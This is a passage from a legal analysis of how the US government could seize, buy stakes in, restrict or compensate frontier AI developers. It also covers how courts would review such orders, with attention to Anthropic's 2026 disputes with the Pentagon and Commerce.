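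TIME (2026) called the conflict with Iran a war in introducing its autumn interview with Trump, but a developer could argue that the country is not legally at war until Congress declares it. A military appeals court accepted a similar argument in 1970, when it held that a law on civilians who accompany the army "in time of war" did not apply in Vietnam. The government would answer that war can be "imminent" without a declaration. The government would have more trouble with the rest of the statutory section, which is about manufacturing in plants. A court might agree that software is a supply a modern army needs, but a training run is hard to describe as manufacturing.

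The wartime communications power, 47 U.S.C. § 606, also lets the president close or take control of radio stations and certain devices that emit radio waves after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. This power does not extend to data centers just because computer chips emit some radio waves. The full text on govinfo requires that a device also be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles", because Congress was worried in 1951 that enemies might navigate by American signals.

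The section's power over wire communication fits better. If the president proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States, he can close or control "any facility or station for wire communication" until six months after the danger ends. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) warns that he can act without asking Congress. President Wilson used a similar power to take over the telephone and telegraph systems in 1918, but that power was no longer in force when Congress considered the bill that added wire facilities to the law, according to a congressional report on the bill.

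A data center sends its output to customers over cables, so government lawyers could argue that it is a wire facility. The developer would reply that the building is mainly for computing, and that the government's reading would cover any office with an internet connection. The government could much more easily argue that the equipment linking the data center to the network is a wire facility. The president could cut off a model's customers by shutting down that equipment, though a training run inside the building could continue.

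### Patents and copyrights without permission

The government has much clearer authority to use an invention than to seize a data center. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, *Patent and copyright cases*, a patent owner whose invention the government uses without a license can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" but cannot make the government stop. The same rule applies when a contractor uses the invention for the government with its consent. KEI's *History of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US* quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that Congress wanted to relieve these contractors of liability entirely.

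This works like a compulsory license. The Pentagon could hire a company to build a model with Google's patented transformer design, and Google could only ask a court for money. According to the Congressional Research Service (1989), the court decides whether the government has "taken" the patent and then calculates how much the government owes. The section also covers copyrighted work, including software, and computer chip layouts.

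Section 1498 would not get the government a copy of Claude's weights, because it settles who pays after the government uses something but doesn't oblige the owner to deliver it. That rarely matters with a patent, because the owner has already published the invention. But a developer keeps its weights and training methods secret, and the section does not mention trade secrets. It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights, since copyright requires a human author and a training process sets the weights' values.

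The section would matter more if the government already held a copy of the weights, for example on a classified network. If copyright protects the weights, officials could make more copies than the contract allowed, and the developer could not stop them with a copyright suit. The developer might still have a claim for breach of contract or loss of a trade secret.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. The amendment does not authorize the taking, so officials still need a statute that does. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. The company objected to a law that let the agency use the data to evaluate competitors'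 products and disclose some of it to the public.

Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on what the government had promised when the company submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978, the pesticide law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. Before 1972 the law gave no such guarantee, and after the 1978 change it specified how the agency would use companies' data. Monsanto had no good reason to expect secrecy in those periods, so it had no claim for data it submitted then.

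A developer that gives officials access to a model under the June 2026 review framework should get a written promise of confidentiality. With that promise, it would have a strong claim if the government passed the weights to a rival. Its claim would be weak if it had agreed to terms that allowed sharing.

The government might instead require developers to surrender a model's weights before selling the model, if Congress passed a law allowing it. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), raisin growers had to give the government part of their crop in some years before they could sell the rest. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking. It distinguished *Monsanto*, reasoning that permission to sell a dangerous pesticide is a valuable government benefit, while permission to sell raisins is not. Government lawyers and developers would dispute whether a frontier model is more like a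 pesticide or raisins. The pesticide comparison is better for a model that can break into computer networks, but Monsanto had to hand over only data about its product, not the product itself.

### A seized mine and a closed mine

The government almost always owes compensation when it takes physical possession of property, but much less often when it only restricts what the owner may do. In 1943 the government took over coal mines to prevent a strike, leaving their managers in place. The Supreme Court made the government cover some of one company's operating losses in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951). In 1942 the government had ordered gold mines to close so that their workers would move to more urgent jobs. The Court denied the gold companies compensation in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) because the government had never occupied or used their mines.

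Courts usually apply *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) to decide whether a restriction on property requires compensation. They weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. If a statute let the president pause a training run, the developer would cite the billions it had committed to chips. The government would cite the Supreme Court's ruling that it owed nothing for closing gold mines during the Second World War, and would probably win if the pause was temporary. A developer whose own leaders had warned of catastrophe would also struggle to argue that it never expected restrictions.

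Copying weights is harder to classify. The developer keeps its model and can still sell it, but the government has overridden the developer's right to exclude others, which *Monsanto* treated as central to a trade secret. If officials copied the weights without consent, a court would probably find a taking. It might award a modest sum if they kept the copy secret, and far more if they gave it to a competitor.

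### What OpenAI would cost

Just compensation normally means fair market value when the property is taken, plus interest if payment is late. It measures the owner's loss, not the property's value to the government. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) put OpenAI's latest valuation at $852 billion in July. By the autumn the company was seeking new funding at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

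| What the government pays for | At $852 billion | At $1.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| The whole company | $852 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| A 5% stake | $42.6 billion | $70 billion |
| A year's delay in paying for the whole company, at an assumed 4% interest | $34 billion | $56 billion |

Even at the lower valuation, the company would cost about 28 times the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request for the DPA. A court might settle on a different figure. Investors in a funding round buy a small stake, often with rights that other shareholders lack, so their price can overstate the value of the whole company. The owners would ask the court to ignore any fall in value caused by the threat of seizure.

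A temporary seizure could also be expensive for the government. During the Second World War, the army took over an Omaha laundry, which lost its customers because it had no other plant to serve them from. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that rent for the building was not enough and that the owner could also claim compensation for the lost business. An AI developer whose customers moved to a rival during a seizure could make the same claim.

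### Paying without an appropriation

An administration could not buy OpenAI unless Congress appropriated the money. But if it seized the company's property and the owners won a takings case in the Court of Federal Claims, the compensation would normally come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation for court judgments with no limit on its size. In theory, a president could therefore seize property worth hundreds of billions of dollars and leave the Treasury to pay for it years later.

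Judges have reasons to resist that result. In *Bell Atlantic v. FCC* (1994), the D.C. Circuit refused to read a general statute as letting regulators make telephone companies house competitors' equipment, partly because the resulting compensation claims would commit money that Congress had not approved. Justice William Douglas argued in *Youngstown* that only Congress can authorize a seizure, because Congress has to pay for it. A high price would therefore make it harder to persuade a court that a 1948 law about plants and mines covers an AI lab.

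Under the communications statute, the president must calculate the compensation and ask Congress to appropriate it. An owner who thinks the amount is too low receives 75% of it and can sue for more.

### The Intel stake

The government avoids most of these problems if the owner agrees to sell. In August 2025 it acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, without a seat on the board. According to Lawfare, the government used money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 program to encourage chip production in the United States. The Biden administration had already awarded Intel nearly $8 billion from the program to build factories. In return for the shares, the Trump administration agreed to pay sooner and to release Intel from many of its obligations.

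The administration published no detailed legal basis. According to Lawfare, it probably relied on the Commerce Department's power to give chipmakers "financial assistance" and to make agreements on terms it considers appropriate. The statute neither authorizes nor forbids taking shares. The Senate never adopted a 2022 amendment that would have required the department to take equity or warrants (rights to buy shares later), but this is fairly weak evidence that the law forbids taking shares, because Congress can decline to require something without forbidding it. The better objection is that the government gave up commitments to build factories, which were the purpose of the program. Lawfare concludes that the deal probably complied with the letter of the law but not its spirit.

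The administration can also use other statutes to take stakes in companies. It appears to have used Title III of the DPA to take a 15% stake in MP Materials, a mining company, and the US International Development Finance Corporation has express authority to buy minority stakes. A majority stake would be legally riskier because, under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, an agency needs specific authorization from Congress to acquire a corporation that will act as an agency.

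The government's Intel stake has been profitable. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the shares were worth as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion. It counts 43 deals for shares or warrants in Trump's second term, costing around $30 billion in total, and says analysts consider the legal authority for many of the deals' terms untested.

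### A stake in OpenAI or Anthropic

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a 5% stake with Trump, Lutnick and Bessent, according to CTV News. Tom's Hardware noted that no other lab had indicated it would take part. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had held no such talks, according to CoinGape.

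In the autumn, Trump was still undecided about taking US stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, telling TIME "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He flatly rejected nationalizing the leading labs in the same interview, TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports. He has also considered a stake in Nvidia, according to TASS's *Trump says US could acquire stake in Nvidia*.

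The Intel deal would be hard to copy with OpenAI or Anthropic. Intel had a large federal grant that officials could exchange for shares, and neither AI company has a comparable one. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that many of the administration's stakes came from money that originally carried no ownership conditions. Buying 5% of OpenAI at its July valuation would cost more than all 43 deals combined. Title III might support an investment in new data centers if Congress renewed it and provided the money.

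OpenAI reportedly offered to give the shares away, so the government would not have to buy them, but officials would still need legal authority to accept them. Dividends and sale proceeds normally go to the Treasury, so passing the money on to citizens would probably require an act of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a law that would transfer much more, giving a public fund 50% of the voting shares of American AI companies.

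A company's gift of shares to the government may not be entirely voluntary when the government also decides on the company's export licenses. Export law forbids the Commerce Department from charging a fee for considering a license application, so an explicit demand for shares in return for a license would be open to challenge. But a company that offered shares in the hope of better treatment would be unlikely to sue.

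Ownership would also give the government a conflict of interest. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest in decisions about limiting the release of OpenAI's models. Officials might be too lenient with OpenAI or too strict with its competitors. Yet a 5% stake on Intel's terms would give the government no board vote on what to train or release. It would have to negotiate that power separately, as it did with the golden share in US Steel.

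### Staff who can leave

The government cannot make researchers stay at a lab it has seized. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, and the DPA's priority power does not extend to employment contracts. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, argues that a lab depends on unwritten knowledge. There is no reliable recipe for a leading model, and a handful of researchers can determine whether a lab stays ahead. Many are already rich, and California does not enforce agreements that bar them from joining a competitor.

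In jhallard's scenario, the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. Three or four senior researchers resign within a month, the remaining staff work more slowly, and investors and customers begin to leave. The government then rescues the company and ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind. This is a thought experiment, and each step could go differently. Anthropic kept growing after the Pentagon excluded it in 2026, but nobody had made its staff build something they opposed. Meta is better evidence that a lab's knowledge is hard to transfer. It hired top researchers from rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and, by jhallard's account, still had not caught up.

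Losing staff matters less if officials want one model for a particular military operation, because the weights keep working after the researchers resign. jhallard expects such a model to fall behind the best commercial systems within about three months. To stay at the frontier, the government would need the researchers' cooperation. It could offer them more money, or appeal to patriotism in a war. If it seized every leading American lab at once, researchers would have fewer places to go, but they could still quit. Some could move abroad, although export controls might limit what they could tell a new employer.

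## How courts review these powers

Which court can hear a company's challenge to one of these orders depends on the statute the government used, as does how much the judges may examine. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, but they still usually accept the government's judgment of a security threat. Even a developer with a good case may win too late, because an order can do most of its damage within days and a lawsuit usually takes months.

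### Routes to court

Most suits against federal agencies rest on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. A company sues in a federal trial court, and the judge can set aside a final decision if it exceeds the agency's authority, violates the Constitution or was made without a required procedure. The judge can also set it aside as "arbitrary and capricious" if officials ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict the evidence. The APA does not cover the president, so a company that objects to a presidential order sues the officials who carry it out, as the steel companies did when they sued Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer over the 1952 seizure of their mills.

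Congress has closed or narrowed this route for several of the powers.

| Power | Where a company sues | What judges can review | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA orders and demands for information | Federal trial court, under the APA | Authority, procedure and reasons | The DPA leaves the president wide discretion |
| Export controls | Federal trial court, outside the APA | Constitutional claims and clear excess of authority | 50 U.S.C. § 4821 rules out ordinary review |
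| IEEPA orders | Usually a federal trial court, under the APA | Authority, procedure and reasons | Judges rarely question the emergency |
| Secrecy orders | Appeal to the commerce secretary, then federal court for compensation | Mainly the amount owed | The act provides no way to ask a judge to lift the order |
| CFIUS decisions | D.C. Circuit only | Constitutional claims, including fair procedure | No review of the president's actions and findings |
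| § 3252 exclusions | Federal trial court, under the APA | Authority, procedure and reasons | Judges defer to predictions of risk |
| § 4713 exclusions | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days of notice | Authority, procedure, constitutional rights and support in the record | The government compiles the record |
| Seizure of property | Federal trial court to stop it, Court of Federal Claims for payment | Authority, then the amount owed | Payment may take years |

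An APA suit requires a final decision, but it need not be a formal one. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated Hegseth's post on X, which barred contractors from all business with Anthropic, as final. The government had asked her to discount the post's plain words because the secretary had no power to order such a boycott. She answered that the APA would be useless if officials could avoid review by exceeding their authority. The post also had real effects, since law firms had warned clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Under this reasoning, a developer can challenge a ban that a cabinet secretary has publicly announced without waiting for a formal order.

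Direct review in the D.C. Circuit saves a company one round of litigation, but the 60-day limit can force it to sue before it knows the government's reasons. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received notice of the § 4713 exclusion on March 4 but did not receive the determination behind it until March 19. By then, it had filed its petition and its emergency request to suspend the exclusion.

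### Suing over an export order

Section 4821 exempts Commerce's work under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) from the APA's rules on judicial review. A company can still bring constitutional claims, or ultra vires claims that officials acted wholly outside the law. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited ultra vires claims to cases where an agency exceeds its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute. The Court compared them to a Hail Mary pass in football, which rarely succeeds.

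Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, sued after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labor. It argued that the Export Control Reform Act did not let Commerce list a company for human rights abuses. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing because the company could not show that Commerce had clearly broken the statute.

Anthropic would have faced the same problem over the June 2026 export order. If the APA had applied, Anthropic could have argued that Commerce gave no sensible reason for cutting off a Canadian engineer or the British government, but a poor explanation is not enough outside the APA. Its best ultra vires argument would have been that Commerce never identified the models as an emerging technology, as § 4817 requires. The government would have answered that skipping a step does not violate a specific prohibition, and that it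 had also relied on the military-intelligence rule. The order might well have survived, even though a judge would have struck down the same order from another agency. A First Amendment claim would have avoided this difficulty, because § 4821 does not clearly bar constitutional claims.

In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. *Youngstown* was different because the government there claimed no statutory authority. Judge Lin relied on *Dalton* when she rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim against the president's order that every agency stop using Claude. She reasoned that Anthropic had cited four procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his own constitutional powers. She still blocked the agencies from carrying out the order, on First and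 Fifth Amendment grounds.

### Independent reading of statutes

Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, particularly if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and has held it consistently.

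This helps AI developers because many of their disputes depend on the meaning of terms in old statutes. A judge need not accept the Pentagon's view that dictating a seller's terms counts as "allocating" a service under the DPA. Commerce would also have trouble defending controls on remote access by citing the weight *Loper Bright* gives to consistent agency interpretations, since it told companies for years that providing computing power was not an export.

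But Congress can deliberately leave a choice to the executive, and courts must still respect that under *Loper Bright*. When the DPA allows "such conditions" as the president considers necessary or appropriate, a judge decides what counts as an allocation and then gives the president considerable freedom to choose the conditions. In export cases, government lawyers could also argue that the old deference survives, because Chief Justice Roberts based *Loper Bright* largely on section 706 of the APA, which § 4821 makes inapplicable. Developers would reply that he also relied on the courts' much older duty to say what the law is. The developers have the stronger argument, but it may not help them much, because a judge hearing an ultra vires claim looks for a clear violation rather than the best reading of the statute.

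### The major questions doctrine and national security

The major questions doctrine goes further than *Loper Bright*. When the stakes are large enough, it requires clear authorization from Congress, even if the government's reading of a statute is plausible. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing the whole power industry away from coal under a little-used provision. A president who used the DPA to license every large training run would be vulnerable to the same argument.

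Judges disagree about whether the major questions doctrine applies to national security. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in a 2025 concurrence that the Court had never applied it in that field, because Congress usually means to give the president flexibility there. One can argue in response that presidents are most tempted to read new authority into old statutes when those statutes grant broad emergency powers. Rozenshtein credited the doctrine with defeating the emergency tariffs in February 2026, but only three justices relied on it in *Learning Resources*. A developer should therefore not build its case on the doctrine if the statute's text already supports the developer's position.

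The major questions doctrine applies more readily to some AI disputes than others. Rozenshtein notes that the DPA is explicitly a law for directing the economy, so a court would not be surprised that it allows compulsion. He thinks the doctrine becomes a bigger problem for the government the further its demands go beyond priority access to an existing product. An order to one company for one military system is unlikely to count as a major question.

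### Deference on the facts

Judges are much more cautious about reviewing the facts of a security threat. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a security clearance, and the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the Navy's reasons. Deciding whom to trust with secrets requires predicting what people will do, which the Court thought outsiders were badly placed to do. If the Pentagon revoked an AI developer's clearance to work on classified projects, a court would probably apply *Egan*. The developer would then have less chance of getting the government's reasons reviewed than Anthropic had over its exclusion.

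The Court showed similar caution in a free speech case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). American activists wanted to teach two groups to pursue their aims peacefully through international law. The State Department had designated both groups as terrorist organizations, and Congress had made it a crime to give such groups training or expert advice. The Court upheld the ban by six votes to three, accepting the government's view that even peaceful help can free a group's resources for violence. It held that officials did not have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle". The government could use that reasoning to defend a ban on serving a foreign army, even if it could not show that a particular answer from an AI model had helped build a weapon.

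The Court decided for itself what the First Amendment means, though, and it read the criminal law as covering only help given in coordination with the groups, so independent advocacy remained legal. A court can therefore accept the government's evidence as true and still rule that the statute does not cover the conduct.

The two Anthropic rulings show how much can depend on this distinction. Even if Anthropic might build its objections to certain military uses into a future model, that would not be the covert subversion that § 3252 requires. Lin found no basis for a designation under that section "even according maximum deference" to the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit majority found the same prediction sufficient under the broader wording of § 4713. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's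 California ruling.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government dropped the Pentagon's original claim that Anthropic could alter an installed model, but the majority found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Courts will probably accept this kind of prediction, so a developer usually does better to argue that the statute doesn't cover the risk, even if the risk is real.

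Courts do not defer to a reason that officials invented after making a decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed the explanation was contrived. Lin applied that case to the Pentagon. Emil Michael swore on March 17 that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later, his second sworn declaration discussed only the danger of future updates. The Pentagon had also produced its entire risk analysis one business day after Hegseth announced the result, whereas officials in the case the government cited in its defense had taken six weeks to reconsider.

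### Evidence the company cannot see

In § 4713 cases, as under IEEPA and section 721, judges may see classified evidence that the company does not. At a July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Lin asked a government lawyer what an Anthropic executive had said about a military operation, a remark the Pentagon treated as a sign of danger. The lawyer replied that the remark was not suitable for the public record (Parloff 2026). He also declined to say whether agencies had expanded their use of Claude since the designation, which Lin thought might reveal whether they really feared the company. Anthropic's lawyer offered to discuss that question in private, provided this did not delay a ruling.

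How much secrecy harms a company depends on what evidence is withheld. If officials withheld the results of a classified cyber test, a developer could run its own tests on the same model and give a judge those results. But the developer could not answer a secret intelligence report about a foreign investor or a stolen login, because it would not know what was in the report. Judges have some ways to limit the harm. When the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok in January 2025, it did not consider the classified evidence the government had submitted. In the California case, the government filed its whole record publicly, so Lin saw no reason why secrecy should have kept the government from warning Anthropic in advance.

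### What a judge can order

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a birthright citizenship case, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that federal courts probably cannot block a policy for everyone in the country. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief, but others must generally sue for themselves or join a class action. This limit changes little when an order targets a single developer, because blocking the order for that developer also lets its customers keep buying. The limit would matter more if Commerce required export licenses from every frontier developer and only one sued, or if a customer such as Legion LegalTech sued alone. In the customer's case, a court could order Commerce to let Legion use Fable 5 and leave other customers without it.

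*CASA* did not decide whether judges can still vacate an agency's decision under the APA, a remedy that cancels the decision for everybody. Developers have reason to prefer that remedy where it is available. It probably isn't available in export cases, because the power to "set aside" agency action comes from § 706 of the APA, which § 4821 makes inapplicable. Export law therefore makes it harder for a developer to win a case and for other companies to benefit from a win.

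A company that wins in court may still be bound by the agency's decision, because judges sometimes send a decision back to the agency without vacating it. Lin noted that the D.C. Circuit had done this when Hesai challenged its designation as a Chinese military company and the court found only procedural errors. The government asked her to do the same for Anthropic, predicting that the Pentagon would correct its paperwork and reach the same result. She refused because the designation also violated the statute's substantive requirements. She also granted an injunction, since vacating the designation would not have stopped agencies from following the president's separate order.

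### Eighteen days and almost seven months

Commerce's June 2026 export order lasted 18 days. The D.C. Circuit ruled on the March exclusion on September 25, 200 days after Anthropic filed its petition, even though the court had agreed to expedite the case. At that pace, an export order as short as June's could end months before a court ruled on it.

A company can ask for temporary protection while its case is pending. Judges consider whether the company is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that money cannot repair, how an order would affect others, and the public interest. Lin granted protection 17 days after Anthropic sued. The D.C. Circuit took four weeks to refuse it, partly because it regarded the company's harm as mainly financial. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) names Judge Henderson as one of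 the three judges who refused, and she later thought Anthropic should win. Parloff reports that the Pentagon kept removing Claude during the case and planned to finish by September 30. A victory for Anthropic on September 25 would have come five days before that date.

A court has little reason to deny a developer relief on the ground that its losses are financial if the developer cannot recover them. The APA does not provide money damages, so a developer that loses customers to an unlawful order usually cannot recover the lost sales from the government. Other claims, such as a taking or breach of contract, are slow and uncertain.

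The government can also withdraw an order before a judge rules and argue that nothing remains to decide, though this does not always end the case. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List after the government had removed his name, because it had not shown that it would not put him back. Commerce would struggle to meet that standard for Fable 5, since Lutnick expressly kept the right to restore the license requirement. But a company whose product is back on sale has little reason to spend another year in court to set a precedent.

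### Courts or settlement

People who expect the courts to restrain the executive can point to the tariff ruling, *Loper Bright* and Lin's decision. In a brief filed for 149 former judges, Gibson Dunn (2026) argues that there is no "national security" exception to ordinary judicial review. Even Thayer, who thinks Lin gave the Pentagon too little deference, agrees that officials cannot end review by invoking national security.

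Those who expect courts to defer can point to the judges who heard Anthropic's appeal. At the argument in May, Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government, and both later voted to uphold it. Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* reports that the panel asked whether the Pentagon had milder ways to end the relationship, which the statute requires it to consider. The majority accepted Hegseth's finding that it had none. The full court may still rehear the case, which would further delay a final answer.

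Rozenshtein's point that a credible threat can be enough suggests a third possibility, that these disputes will rarely reach a judge. Anthropic sued over the exclusion, through which it lost one customer and some of that customer's contractors. Congress had provided a clear right to sue in that case. Anthropic negotiated over the export order, which took its two best products off the market and left it with only the hardest kind of claim. Other developers will probably make the same calculation. If they do, courts will have the fewest chances to define the powers that can hurt a company fastest.
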